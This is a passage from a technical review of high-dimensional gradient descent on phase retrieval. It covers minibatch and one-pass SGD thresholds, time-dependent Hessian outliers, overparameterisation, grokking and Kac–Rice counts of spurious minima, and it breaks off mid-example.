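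Kamali and Urbani therefore studied a related problem with simpler equations, in which each measurement is a quadratic form θ*ᵀJθ* with its own random matrix J. Starting from an overlap of 10⁻⁴, they measured how long ordinary minibatch descent takes to reach the signal, and extrapolated to the α at which this time becomes infinite. The estimated threshold was 2.28 for full batches, 2.26 for b = 0.2 and 1.84 for b = 0.1. A difference of 0.02 means little in a fitted threshold. The result for b = 0.1 is more convincing, because descent with b = 0.1 still reaches the signal in finite time at α = 2.28. So minibatch noise can lower the threshold even for infinite d, at least in this model.

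Neither calculation is a proof. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, prove mean-field equations for ordinary minibatches that contain a vanishing fraction of the data, down to one sample per step. During one pass through the data, the algorithm draws each sample a random number of times, so a Poisson process replaces the on-off variable. With very small steps, the equations reduce to those of gradient flow, so the benefit of ordinary minibatches again depends on the step size. The theorem allows warm starts and any fixed number of passes, but it requires a gradient with bounded derivatives, which excludes the plain squared loss of phase retrieval.

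### When a better start ends worse

Mignacco and colleagues also examined where full-batch descent gets stuck. They fixed one data set at α = 2 and ran descent 50 times from each of three starting overlaps, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. By a time of about 10, every run from 0.8 had recovered the signal. Some runs that started lower also reached an overlap of 0.8 but then got stuck. Some runs that started above 0.6 were still stuck after others that started below 0.6 had succeeded. This compares individual runs, so it does not mean that a worse start is better on average.

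A difference in the label law may explain this. At a fresh start with overlap 0.8, the rest of θ is random and independent of the data, so ŷ and y are Gaussians with correlation 0.8. A run that reaches 0.8 from a lower overlap has already adjusted the rest of θ to fit the samples, so its label law, gradient and Hessian are different. It may be at a minimum even though a fresh start at the same overlap would still have a slope to descend.

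These warm starts are meant to imitate spectral estimates, which can reach an overlap of about 0.5 at α = 2. Unlike the warm starts, a spectral estimate depends on the data used in the descent.

### Using each sample once

One-pass descent, also called online SGD, takes one step per sample and then discards the sample, so θ is always independent of the next sample. On average, each step follows the slope of the average loss, which has no spurious minima. But the number of steps can't exceed n, so a slower escape from the equator requires more samples as well as more time.

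Tan and Vershynin (2023), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Initialization Solves Non-smooth, Non-convex Phase Retrieval*, analysed this algorithm for the loss (|ŷ| − |y|)², without fixing the length of θ. Their step size is 1/d. Each step then moves θ onto the nearer of the two hyperplanes on which |ŷ| = |y|. Two numbers are enough to follow the descent, the squared length r² and the component s along the signal. With ψ for the angle between θ and θ*, the average changes per sample are

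- (1 − r²)/d for r²,
- (1 − s − (2ψ − sin 2ψ)/π)/d for s.

Near the equator, with r = 1, the second expression is about 0.27·s/d. At this rate, s needs about 1.8 log d samples per dimension to grow from 1/√d to order one, or 13 at d = 1,000 and 25 at d = 1,000,000.

The proof is hardest at the beginning, when s is near 1/√d, because its random changes over d steps are as large as its systematic growth and could push it back to zero. Tan and Vershynin bound the second and fourth moments of s to show that it is unlikely to stay close to zero. After that, the systematic growth dominates. The theorem guarantees, with probability about 0.8 for large d, that the descent gets close to ±θ* after on the order of d log d samples from any start, even one exactly perpendicular to the signal. Each further sample then multiplies the bound on the squared error by 1 − 1/(2d).

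The plain squared loss needs more care, because its gradient grows with the cube of the length of θ. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, uses a step size of c/d and takes d to infinity. Near the equator, the squared length u of θ obeys

du/dt = 8u(1 − 3u) + 16c·u(15u² − 6u + 3),

where one unit of time is d/c samples. The first term comes from the average loss and drives u towards 1/3, the squared length of the saddles. The second comes from the noise in the steps and always makes θ longer. If c exceeds (√10 − 1)/24, about 0.090, the noise wins at every length and θ grows without limit. For smaller c, the length settles at a stable value unless it starts too large.

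At that stable length, a small overlap grows on average at a rate of 12(1 − u). For c = 0.05, u is 0.44, and the overlap reaches order one after about 1.5 log d samples per dimension. Without label noise, u is below 1 for every c up to the critical value, so the average drift points away from the equator. The drift can reverse only if the noise variance exceeds 4, which is twice the variance of the squared projection, and only for a narrow range of large step sizes.

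### What reusing the data gains

Both analyses lead to d log d samples, and at least one standard setting requires that many when steps are of order 1/d. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that one-pass descent on the sphere needs at least order d log d samples for weak recovery when the information exponent is 2. Their result applies to the correlation loss, which for phase retrieval is −(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ²ŷᵢ². Full-batch descent could in principle need fewer samples, because it can take log d steps on the same data.

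Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, show that this depends on the label function. For the correlation loss on the sphere, the sample sizes are:

| Label function | One-pass descent | Full-batch gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| z² | order d log d | fails if n grows more slowly than d log d |
| z², levelling off at a constant | order d log d | order d |

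For z², the correlation loss equals −θᵀMθ, where M is the matrix that Wirtinger flow uses for its spectral start. Gradient flow on the sphere therefore converges to the leading eigenvector of M. With too few samples, the input xₖ with the largest label pulls this eigenvector away from the signal, as it does in the spectral start, and the final overlap tends to zero.

The squared loss does not have this failure. Expanding (ŷ² − y²)² gives the correlation term plus a ŷ⁴ term. If θ points along xₖ, then ŷₖ is about √d, and this one sample adds about d²/n = d/α to the average loss. The squared loss therefore penalises the direction that attracts descent on the correlation loss.

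Truncation removes the large labels. Kovačević and colleagues replace z² by a function that levels off near a constant m, both in the labels and in the model's predictions. Anyone with phase retrieval data can do the same, since the truncated label is a function of the original one. The gradient is then −A(θ)θ, with a matrix A(θ) that changes during the descent. They prove that, for all θ at once, its largest eigenvalue is close to 6, the second is close to 2, and the leading eigenvector is close to the signal. Gradient flow from a random start then ends with an overlap of at least

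1 − C(e^(−m/2) + (d/n)^(1/5)),

provided n is at least a constant times m⁴d. In their simulations with m = 8, the curves of overlap against α for different d nearly coincide, while for z² the required α grows like log d.

This first theorem proves weak recovery but does not bound the time. A second theorem proves strong recovery, using the truncated squared loss and an initial θ of length d⁻¹⁵. While θ is that short, its predictions are negligible and each step multiplies θ by I + ηA, where A is now a fixed matrix and η is the step size. The component along the signal grows by a factor of about 1 + 6η per step, and the other components grow by at most about 1 + 2η. Gradient descent therefore computes a spectral estimate before θ is long enough for the rest of the loss to matter. It reaches the neighbourhood of the signal after order (log d)/η steps, and the error then shrinks geometrically.

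So order d samples are enough for gradient descent from a random direction, at least with truncated labels. Cai and colleagues had already shown that other modified losses have no spurious minima with order d samples, but they did not bound the number of steps. With a fixed step size, full-batch descent evaluates order d log d single-sample gradients in total, as many as one-pass descent, so reusing the data reduces the number of samples but not the computation. These theorems do not cover the plain squared loss at fixed α. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2026) proves that message passing from a random start reaches its sharp thresholds for weak and strong recovery, so a random start does not by itself require an extra factor of log d in the number of samples.

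Kovačević and colleagues do not calculate the constant in front of d, but Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, predict one for a different model of the same data. They fit the labels y² with a single neuron that outputs a smooth version of max(0, ŷ), using a loss that grows only linearly for large errors. They use a rigorous form of dynamical mean-field theory to prove that, as d goes to infinity, full-batch descent from a random start has zero overlap with the signal after any fixed number of steps, even though it keeps fitting the samples.

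They then calculate the Hessian along this path. When α exceeds about 6.0, the Hessian at late times has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is correlated with the signal. In simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000, the success rate rises near this value of α. Descent from the best spectral estimate needs about a fifth as many samples. The Hessian result is a theorem, assuming that the limiting path settles down. The argument from this result to recovery is heuristic, because the escape takes a number of steps that grows like log d.

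Montanari and Wang consider the 2020 explanation of phase retrieval broadly correct but point out that its method is not exact in general. The method takes the label law from threshold states, whereas mean-field theory gives the label law along the path that gradient descent follows.

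## 2024–2025: the descent begins with a view of the signal and then loses it

The 2020 simulations of phase retrieval recovered the signal at lower sample ratios than the theory of threshold states allowed. Bonnaire and colleagues found a likely reason by following the Hessian through the whole descent instead of computing it only at the end. Over a wide range of α, the Hessian at a random start has a downhill direction correlated with the signal, but this direction disappears as the loss falls. In infinite dimension, it disappears before the descent has moved appreciably along it. At the dimensions people simulate, the descent often has enough time to move along it. The journal version, *The role of the time-dependent Hessian in high-dimensional optimization* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2025), keeps this explanation but seems to give a lower estimate than the earlier version of where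 the threshold states become unstable.

### Three regimes

Bonnaire and colleagues mostly use the normalised loss with a = 1. They look for an informative direction, meaning an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue outside the bulk and a nonzero overlap with the signal. Given the joint distribution of ŷ and y, the outlier equation from the 2020 theory determines whether such a direction exists. At a random start, ŷ and y are independent standard Gaussians, and the equation gives a threshold of α = 1.13.

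The label law at the threshold states has no such simple form, so they sampled it by running descent with the overlap held at zero until the loss settled. They averaged over the resulting pairs (ŷ, y) and extrapolated from d = 512, 1,024 and 2,048. This gave a second threshold of 6.55, and hundreds of runs at d = 8,192 gave the same value. As a check, they applied the same procedure to random starts, and it reproduced the value 1.13. The replica method, with the one-step assumption used in 2020, gave 6.9 for the threshold states. They expect a more refined assumption to make the two values agree.

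In the limit of large d, a random start then has three possible outcomes:

| Sample ratio (a = 1) | Hessian at the start | Where the descent goes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.13 | no informative direction | into a threshold state with zero overlap |
| 1.13 to 6.55 | one informative direction | into a threshold state with zero overlap |
| Above 6.55 | one informative direction | to the signal, because the threshold states are saddles |

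The new regime is the middle one, where every random start has a downhill direction towards the signal, but gradient descent ends at a point that has no such direction.

The value 1.13 coincidentally equals the rounded threshold for full recovery by approximate message passing. The message-passing threshold depends only on how the data are generated, while this one depends on the loss and moves to about 2.15 when a = 0.1.

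### How fitting the labels hides the signal

An outlier can appear below the bulk only if samples with a large y² have low curvature weights, and fitting the labels reverses this pattern. For a = 1, the weight at a random start, averaged over ŷ, is 10.5 at y² = 0.1 and −0.8 at y² = 4. With a perfect fit, the weights at these two values would be 0.7 and 6.4.

As descent from the equator moves the weights partway from the first pattern to the second, the outlier moves back towards the bulk and eventually merges with it. Bonnaire and colleagues call this a dynamical BBP transition. The transition happens immediately at α = 1.13. The informative direction lasts longer as α grows, for example 3 units of time at α ≈ 5.05, and this time becomes infinite at α = 6.55.

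In the matrix–tensor model, fitting the data cannot weaken the hidden direction in this way, so there was no reason to examine the beginning of the descent in the earlier theory.

### How long the escape takes

If the overlap grows exponentially from 1/√d, at a rate κ, while the informative direction exists, it reaches order one at

t = ln(d)/(2κ).

This is 3.1/κ at d = 512 and 6.9/κ at d = 1,000,000, so a problem with about 2,000 times as many unknowns takes only a little more than twice as long.

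If the direction disappears after a time t₀, the overlap can reach order one only when d is below roughly e^(2κt₀). This limit is about 22,000 for κt₀ = 5 and about 485 million for κt₀ = 10, since doubling t₀ squares it. At α ≈ 5.05, where the window lasts 3 time units, κ would have to average 1.04 for d = 512 and 2.3 for d = 1,000,000.

The growth rate is not constant, because the curvature towards the signal weakens during the descent, so κt₀ stands for the rate integrated over the whole window. For large d, this total depends on α and hardly on d. At any fixed α in the middle regime, descent from a random start must therefore fail once d is large enough, but the required d can be too large to simulate.

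Bonnaire and colleagues show a run at d = 2,048 and α = 3.1, less than half of 6.55. The initial overlap typically has a magnitude of about 0.022. From the start, the Hessian has a single negative eigenvalue outside the bulk. The loss drops quickly and then stays on a plateau for most of the run, while the overlap grows to a magnitude of about 0.4. This 18-fold increase takes a time of 2.9/κ at a constant rate. The plateau is therefore well away from the equator, near a saddle with a downhill direction towards −θ*. The loss finally falls to zero and the overlap ends at −1.

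So during the window, the estimate only has to move far enough from the equator that it next slows down at a saddle; it does not have to reach the signal. The minima on the equator can remain stable throughout, because the descent has missed them.

This also helps with a question that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues left open in 2020, because their success curves were compatible with either a finite threshold or one that grows like log d. If the window explains those curves, both descriptions are partly right. As d increases, the descent needs a longer window and hence a larger α, so the observed transition rises with log d. But the window becomes infinitely long at a finite α, so the transition cannot rise past that value.

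Bonnaire and colleagues present this as the explanation of the 2020 gap, but those simulations used the plain squared loss, and the calculated boundaries apply only to the normalised loss. At a random start, the Hessian of the plain squared loss has no lower edge, so there is no outlier whose disappearance one could time. The same mechanism is still plausible, because a small overlap can grow early in the descent.

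### Holding the overlap at zero

One can test the time argument at moderate d. If early successes come from the growth of a small initial overlap, then preventing that growth should remove those successes.

Bonnaire and colleagues did this by removing the component of θ along the signal after every step. The loss still falls, because the estimate can fit the labels with all its other directions, and it levels off at a point on the equator. After 60,000 such steps they removed the constraint and let ordinary gradient descent continue. By then any temporary informative direction has gone. The descent can leave the equator only if the state it has reached is itself unstable towards the signal. (That state is not exactly a critical point, because the gradient need not vanish along the signal, but this component is smaller than the length of a typical gradient by a factor of √d.)

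They compared these runs with ordinary random starts, using a step size of 0.006 and up to 9,000 log₂ d steps (81,000 at d = 512). With random starts, most runs succeed at α well below 6.55, and the α needed for a given success rate keeps increasing with log d from d = 256 to d = 8,192. With the constraint, the success curves for d = 512, 1,024 and 2,048 move to larger α and come together near 5.5.

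The difference between the two sets of runs is good evidence for the explanation. If the 2020 theory had simply put the instability of the threshold states too high, holding the overlap at zero first would have changed little. The result also depends little on the simulation details. With steps ten times smaller and the same total time, the transition after the constraint was at about 5.65. Lengthening the constrained phase beyond 30,000 steps did not change the success rate.

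They repeated the comparison for a = 0.1:

| | a = 1 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Informative direction at a random start above | 1.13 | 2.15 |
| Threshold states unstable above, from the sampled label law | 6.55 | 4.65 |
| Recovery after holding the overlap at zero, from about | 5.5 | 4.5 |

For a = 0.1 the last two values nearly agree. For a = 1 they differ by one sample per dimension, which Bonnaire and colleagues attribute to possible further finite-size effects. Later results are consistent with this explanation. In 2026, Maillard and colleagues extended the constrained runs to positive overlaps. They quote the finite-size analysis in the journal version as giving a transition near 5.55 for a = 1 and near 4.0 for a = 0.01. The constrained runs of the first preprint also began to succeed near 5.55. The boundary of 1.13 at the start follows from a known label law and is not in doubt, but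 the upper boundary for a = 1 is better given as a range from 5.5 to 6.6 than as exactly 6.55.

The table also shows that an informative start does not guarantee an easy descent. Lowering a from 1 to 0.1 nearly doubles the number of samples needed to see the signal in the initial Hessian. But the threshold states become unstable with fewer samples, and in the simulations a = 0.1 also needed fewer samples for recovery, both from random starts and after the constrained phase.

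Bonnaire and colleagues also used the informative direction before it disappears. They computed the lowest eigenvector of the Hessian at a random point and started the descent from it. This is a spectral start whose matrix comes from the loss itself instead of a specially chosen preprocessing function. For a = 1, the descent achieved strong recovery from α ≈ 2.14 upward. Between 1.13 and 2.14, it ended with an overlap that was clearly nonzero but below 0.99. Even from this start, minima away from the equator evidently still trap the descent at these low sample ratios.

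### Wider estimates and the first Hessian

*Overparametrization bends the landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2025) studies how giving the estimate more parameters than it needs affects the view of the signal at the start. The estimate consists of p vectors, and its prediction is the average of their squared projections. The labels are generated in the same way from p* hidden vectors. The case p = p* = 1 is ordinary phase retrieval, and p > p* is overparameterised. The same enlargement removes spurious minima in the landscape proofs, but here p stays fixed as d grows, and the calculation covers only the Hessian at a random start.

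Increasing p generally lowers the sample ratio at which an informative direction appears. For very large p and the most favourable loss, the threshold falls to p*/2. When p* = 1, this is 0.5, below which no method can achieve weak recovery.

The outlier equation makes this limit easy to understand for p* = 1. With many random vectors, the average of the squared projections is close to 1 for every sample. The curvature weights then become proportional to

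(1 − y²)/(a + y²),

which no longer depends on the estimate. Apart from its sign, this is the form of the preprocessing function that Mondelli and Montanari found to be optimal for spectral estimates. A single random vector adds its own randomness to the weights and obscures the labels. Many vectors average that randomness away. Putting these weights into the outlier equation gives a threshold of (1 + a)/2, so reaching 0.5 requires a small a as well as a large p. At a = 1 the threshold falls only from 1.13 to 1.

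For a given p, the threshold first decreases with a and then increases. For p = p* = 1, the outlier equation puts the minimum near a = 1.1, where the threshold is about 1.11, so the usual choice a = 1 is almost the best one for the initial Hessian. Annesi and colleagues find that the kind of transition changes exactly at this minimum:

- For smaller a, the transition is continuous. The density of eigenvalues near the lower edge of the bulk rises like a square root, and the overlap of the lowest eigenvector with the signal grows gradually from zero as α passes the threshold.
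- For larger a, it is discontinuous. The density near the edge is exponentially small, and the overlap jumps to a positive value at the threshold.

The case p = 1 shows why the edge is thin. A weight comes within ε of its lower bound of −4 only if the label is very large, with y² at least about 4a/ε, and the probability of this is roughly e^(−2a/ε). As a grows, fewer samples have such weights, so fewer eigenvalues lie near the edge. An outlier approaching a thin edge has hardly any eigenvalues close to it, so its eigenvector mixes little with others and keeps a finite share of the signal right up to the transition.

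Discontinuous transitions have another logarithmic finite-size effect. If the eigenvalue density at a distance x from the edge of the bulk is proportional to e^(−A/x), where A is a constant, then a matrix with d eigenvalues typically has none within about A/ln d of the edge. The bulk therefore stops short of its limiting edge, and an informative eigenvalue can lie outside it at an α where the infinite-dimensional theory predicts none. Annesi and colleagues find that the lowest eigenvector becomes informative well below the predicted threshold in these cases. They also estimate a second, lower threshold below which the initial Hessian contains no information about the signal.

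In a few cases, greater overparameterisation (a larger p) slightly raises the infinite-dimensional threshold. But it also makes the transition more discontinuous, and the stronger finite-size effect tends to offset this increase. Annesi and colleagues therefore expect wider estimates to do better in practice. This remains an expectation for the descent itself, because they do not calculate how the Hessian changes after the start. The comparison between a = 1 and a = 0.1 is a reason for caution, since the loss with the better initial Hessian had the worse threshold states.

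### From one neuron to feature learning

Montanari and Wang also derive their threshold of about 6.0 for a single neuron from the Hessian along the descent. For each fixed number of steps t, they take d to infinity and obtain a sample ratio above which the Hessian has an informative direction. This ratio tends to about 6.0 as t grows.

This corresponds to the upper boundary of Bonnaire and colleagues, where the direction has to persist for an arbitrarily long time. The values are close, but the models and losses differ, so the agreement does not confirm either number. The early window also seems to matter less in Montanari and Wang's model, since their simulations at moderate d agree with the infinite-dimensional value. They count a run as successful when the overlap reaches 0.5, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues require 0.99.

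The best spectral method needs only 0.5 samples per dimension for weak recovery, a twelfth of this threshold. Montanari and Wang explain the gap by treating the late Hessian as the matrix of a spectral method. Gradient descent in effect moves along this matrix's lowest eigenvector, but the weights in the matrix depend on the loss, the neuron and the earlier steps, and are not chosen to reveal the signal.

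The same picture explains a simple form of grokking, in which a network first fits its training data without improving on new data, then suddenly improves much later. In a run at d = 5,000 and α = 17.5, the training loss falls while the test loss stays near its initial value. Then the neuron turns towards the signal, and the two losses meet at about 0.6. Both stay above zero because one such neuron cannot reproduce a square. The delay occurs because the initial overlap is small and has to grow along the informative direction. Close to the threshold, the negative eigenvalue is nearly zero, so this growth is very slow. At d = 5,000, gradient flow needs a time of about 43 if the eigenvalue's magnitude is 0.1, and ten times as long if it is 0.01. Grokking is therefore hard to observe just above the threshold, even though the theory predicts it there.

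Montanari and Wang's general result covers networks with any fixed number of neurons and labels that depend on several projections. They use "feature learning" to mean finding the directions behind these projections. A direction is easy if some function of the label is correlated with the projection on it, so that the gradient reveals it within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, it is hard. In phase retrieval, the only direction is hard because the label is the same for z and −z.

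A label can have both easy and hard directions. For example, if it depends on two projections z₁ and z₂ and does not change when they are swapped, the sum z₁ + z₂ generally gives an easy direction. The difference z₁ − z₂ gives a hard one, because swapping the projections reverses its sign without changing the label. Montanari and Wang prove that the network's weights remain nearly perpendicular to the hard directions after any fixed number of steps, however well the network has learned the easy ones. Above a threshold in α, the Hessian at that stage has negative outlier eigenvalues whose eigenvectors are correlated with the hard directions. The threshold depends on the label law produced by the earlier steps, and hence on the network's width, activation function, loss and starting point.

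## 2020–2026: counting the minima and locating trivialisation

Montanari and Wang calculate the Hessian along the path of the descent, which doesn't determine how many spurious minima the landscape contains or at what α the last ones disappear. Cai and colleagues had proved that several losses, including one closely related to the normalised loss, have no spurious minima above some finite α, but nobody knows its value. Since 2019, researchers have tried to calculate this threshold by counting critical points with the Kac–Rice formula, which had already been used to locate the trivialisation threshold in the matrix–tensor model.

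### Counting zeros, then critical points

Take a smooth random function f of one variable and count its zeros in an interval. Mark the stretches where f lies between −ε/2 and ε/2. Around a zero with slope f′, the stretch has length ε/|f′|, so multiplying its length by |f′|/ε makes every zero count exactly once. Averaging over the random functions and letting ε shrink to zero gives

E[number of zeros] = ∫ pₓ(0) · E[ |f′(x)| given f(x) = 0 ] dx,

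where pₓ(0) is the probability density of f(x) at zero.

The function f(x) = a cos x + b sin x, with independent standard Gaussians a and b, is an easy test because it always has two zeros between 0 and 2π. At every x, f(x) is a standard Gaussian, with density 0.399 at zero. The slope is another standard Gaussian, independent of f(x), and its average absolute value is 0.798. The product of the density and this average is 0.318, or 1/π, and integrating it from 0 to 2π gives 2.

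Mark Kac and Stephen Rice derived formulas of this kind in the 1940s. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) describes the general version as a way of counting the solutions of N equations. For critical points, the equations set every component of the gradient to zero. The determinant of the Hessian, which is the product of its eigenvalues, takes the place of the slope:

E[number of critical points] = ∫ p_θ(0) · E[ |det Hess R̂(θ)| given grad R̂(θ) = 0 ] dθ.

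The integral runs over the sphere, and p_θ(0) is the density of the gradient at zero. To count only points with a certain loss or index, one can put that condition inside the expectation (Ros and Fyodorov, *The high-d landscapes paradigm*, 2022).

The number of critical points often grows exponentially with d, so theorists calculate a growth rate per dimension, (1/d) log E[number], in the limit of large d, called the annealed complexity. If it equals 0.01, the average number is about e^(0.01d). In 2004, Yan Fyodorov used the formula in growing dimension and obtained the determinant from random-matrix theory. *Landscape complexity beyond invariance and the elastic manifold* (2021) calls this a breakthrough.

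### A loss that is not Gaussian

Fyodorov's approach suits landscapes that are Gaussian random functions, such as the noise in the matrix–tensor model. The gradient and Hessian at any given point are then Gaussian too. In phase retrieval the inputs are Gaussian, but the loss is a nonlinear function of them, so its gradient is not Gaussian.

Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, solved this problem by first fixing the pairs of projections (ŷᵢ, yᵢ), which determines the slopes ℓ′ and the curvature weights wᵢ. The remaining parts of the inputs are still Gaussian and independent of the pairs, so the gradient becomes a sum of Gaussian vectors with known coefficients, and the Hessian becomes a weighted sample covariance matrix, as in the 2020 theory of threshold states. The method needs α above 1 because, with fewer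 samples than dimensions, critical points can form continuous families, which can't be counted one by one.

### Deriving the complexity

The average number of critical points with overlap q is a product of several factors that grow or shrink exponentially with d. Factors that change more slowly, such as powers of d, do not affect the complexity.

The first factor is the area of the part of the sphere with overlap close to q. This is about (2πe/d)^(d/2), the area of the whole sphere, times (1 − q²)^(d/2), which is about 1 near the equator.

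Next comes the label law ν, the distribution of the pairs (ŷᵢ, yᵢ) over the samples. At a point chosen without looking at the data, the pairs are independent draws from μ_q, the law of two standard Gaussians with correlation q. By Sanov's theorem, the chance that n such draws look like a different law ν is about e^(−nH), where

H(ν|μ_q) = ∫ log(dν/dμ_q) dν

is the relative entropy. Suppose that the projections at a point on the equator look like Gaussians with correlation 0.5 although q = 0. Then H = 0.144, and at α = 6 and d = 512 the chance is about e^(−442). A point that fits the labels without knowing the signal is therefore extremely rare, but the sphere is large enough to contain such points.

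The gradient also has to vanish. Given the pairs, its d − 2 components perpendicular to θ and θ* are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance A/n, where A is the average of ℓ′² under ν. Their joint density at zero is about (n/2πA)^(d/2). The remaining component, towards the signal, depends only on the pairs, so it gives a condition on ν:

E[(y − qŷ) ℓ′(ŷ, y)] = 0.

The logarithm of the last factor, the determinant, is the sum of the logarithms of the absolute eigenvalues, or about d·κ(ν), where κ(ν) is the average of these logarithms over the spectrum. One can use the typical spectrum because a noticeable change in the overall eigenvalue distribution has a probability of order e^(−cd²), which no factor of order e^(cd) can offset. Conditioning on a zero gradient changes the Hessian only by a low-rank matrix, which does not affect the average.

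Multiplying these factors, taking the logarithm and dividing by d gives

Σ(q, ν) = ½ + ½ log α + ½ log(1 − q²) − ½ log A + κ(ν) − α H(ν|μ_q).

The average number is a sum of contributions from all label laws. For large d the largest exponential dominates this sum, so the complexity is the maximum of Σ over all ν that satisfy the condition on the gradient. For points with loss e, the maximum is taken only over those ν that also give ℓ an average of e.

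A loss without a signal, ℓ = ŷ, shows that the formula works. Here R̂(θ) is the projection of θ on the mean of the inputs, a vector of length 1/√α. It has exactly two critical points on the sphere, a maximum and a minimum, with losses ±1/√α. In the formula, ℓ′ = 1 and A = 1. If m is the average of ŷ, the Hessian is −m times the identity, so κ = log|m|. The least costly way to give ŷ the average m is to shift its Gaussian distribution, for which H = m²/2. Leaving out the term in q, the formula becomes

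½ + ½ log α + log|m| − αm²/2.

The maximum is 0, at m² = 1/α. Zero is the correct complexity for two points, and the formula also gives their losses correctly. In 2019 Maillard and colleagues verified that the complexity is zero for this loss and for ℓ = ŷ², whose critical points are the eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix.

### Finding the best label law

A maximum over all label laws looks hard to compute, because a law has infinitely many parameters. The problem simplifies when the whole bulk of the Hessian lies at or above zero. One can then write κ with the same number λ that located the bulk in the 2020 theory:

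κ = log(λ/α) − 1 − αμ/λ + α E[log(1 + w/λ)],

where λ solves μ = λ(E[w/(λ + w)] − 1/α), and μ is again the average of ŷℓ′. For fixed values of λ and A, every term that depends on ν is now an average under ν, except the relative entropy, and so is every condition. The best law must then be μ_q times the exponential of a weighted sum of the averaged functions.

In 2026 Maillard and colleagues used this to reduce the search to a few numbers. For given λ and A, they find six weights by convex minimisation, then adjust λ and A. Computing one solution takes about a minute on a laptop. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, reached a similar reduction at the same time for other generalized linear models.

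The solution describes the critical points as well as counting them, because the best ν is the predicted label law at typical points of the chosen kind. Two of its factors show what minima on the equator look like. One is exp(−ℓ′²/2αA), which favours pairs with a small slope. For the normalised loss,

ℓ′ = 4ŷ(ŷ² − y²)/(a + y²),

so the slope vanishes at ŷ = ±y and at ŷ = 0. The other factor is λ + w. It disfavours ŷ = 0, where the curvature weight is negative. The predictions therefore concentrate near ŷ = ±y, which means that the estimate fits most labels closely even though its overlap with the signal is zero.

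### Three counts

The maximum described so far includes every critical point. Most of these do not matter for gradient descent, which easily leaves a saddle with many descending directions. Maillard and colleagues therefore compare three counts:

| Count | Requirement on the Hessian | Complexity at q = 0, for a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All critical points | none | positive at every α |
| Saddles with few descending directions, and minima | bulk at or above zero | positive at every α |
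| Upper bound on minima | bulk at or above zero, and no negative curvature along the signal | negative above α ≈ 7.49 |

"Few" means that the number of descending directions grows more slowly than d. Requiring this costs little extra work. The bulk stays at or above zero if

E[(w/(λ + w))²] ≤ 1/α,

which is the condition for the edge of the bulk with an inequality in place of the equality. It is another average under ν.

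The count in the middle row had served as an upper bound on the number of minima since *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2025). It cannot be exact if some Hessians have isolated negative eigenvalues, because one eigenvalue among d does not change the bulk. An exact count would need the probability that each isolated eigenvalue stays above zero, which can be exponentially small in d and would then change the complexity. In 2019 Maillard and colleagues identified this as the next problem to solve and called it hard.

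The 2026 paper takes a shortcut. At a minimum the curvature cannot be negative in any direction, so in particular it cannot be negative along the signal. At overlap q this means

E[w (y − qŷ)²]/(1 − q²) ≥ μ,

which is again an average under ν. Adding the condition removes some saddles and no minima, so the result is still an upper bound on the number of minima, but a tighter one.

### Why one more condition gives a finite threshold

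The average loss is constant on the equator, so the landscape there is shaped entirely by sampling noise. More data weaken this noise but do not necessarily reduce the number of minima, just as dividing a function by ten leaves all its minima in place. A minimum along the equator can still have a descending direction towards the signal, which makes it a saddle with one descending direction, and the second count includes such saddles. This would explain why Maillard and colleagues find no finite α at which that count becomes negative on the equator. Away from the equator the average loss has a slope, and even the count of all critical points can become negative there.

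The condition on the curvature excludes these saddles. If ŷ and y were independent, as at a random point of the equator, the average curvature towards the signal would be about −5 for a = 1 and −129 for a = 0.01. Raising it to zero requires a label law clearly different from that of independent Gaussians, so the relative entropy H must exceed some fixed positive number. The term αH, which is subtracted in the complexity, then grows in proportion to α, while the other terms grow at most logarithmically, so the complexity must become negative at some finite α.

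At lower α the condition makes no difference, because points on the equator can fit the labels so well that the curvature along the signal is positive anyway. For a = 0.01, the second and third counts agree up to α ≈ 7.0. They differ above that, and the bound on minima drops to zero by α = 7.49.

### The instability moves down through the minima

Below α ≈ 7.49, the bound on minima is positive only within a band of losses. It is zero at both ends of the band and largest at a loss in between, where the typical minima are. The band narrows as α grows and disappears at 7.49. At every α that Maillard and colleagues examined, there are fewer minima at positive overlap than on the equator, so those on the equator are the last to disappear.

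In the matrix–tensor model, the highest minima were also the most numerous and the only marginally stable ones. Here, a whole band of minima is marginally stable, and the most numerous ones lie inside the band rather than at its top. Marginal stability alone is therefore not enough to identify which minima trap gradient descent. Because the size of the basins of attraction is unknown, Maillard and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that the typical minima do.

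For each loss in the band, the calculation gives a label law, and the outlier equation of the 2020 theory then shows whether the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue related to the signal. Maillard and colleagues extended that equation to all overlaps. On the equator, for a = 0.01, they find the following sequence:

| Sample ratio α | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2.76 | the highest minima become unstable towards the signal |
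| between 2.76 and 4.39 | the typical minima become unstable |
| 4.39 | the lowest minima become unstable |
| 7.49 | the bound on the number of minima becomes negative |

Urbani had objected that different minima in phase retrieval need not lose stability at the same number of samples per dimension. The table supports this, as the numbers for the highest and lowest minima differ by 1.6.

The thresholds are generally higher for larger a. For a = 1, typical minima become unstable at α = 5.94. The constrained runs of Bonnaire and colleagues began to succeed at about α = 5.5, which is closer to this threshold than to the earlier predictions of 6.55 and 6.9.

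### Why the minima disappear before 7.49

From α ≈ 4.39 on, the calculation gives a negative eigenvalue at every loss in the band, so the points still included in the bound between 4.39 and 7.49 are mostly saddles. Maillard and colleagues therefore say that the true trivialisation happens at a smaller α, although they still call 7.49 the "trivialisation threshold".

It may seem odd that these points pass the test of curvature along the signal and still have a descending direction related to it. A matrix with two rows shows how this can happen:

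( 1  2 )
( 2  1 )

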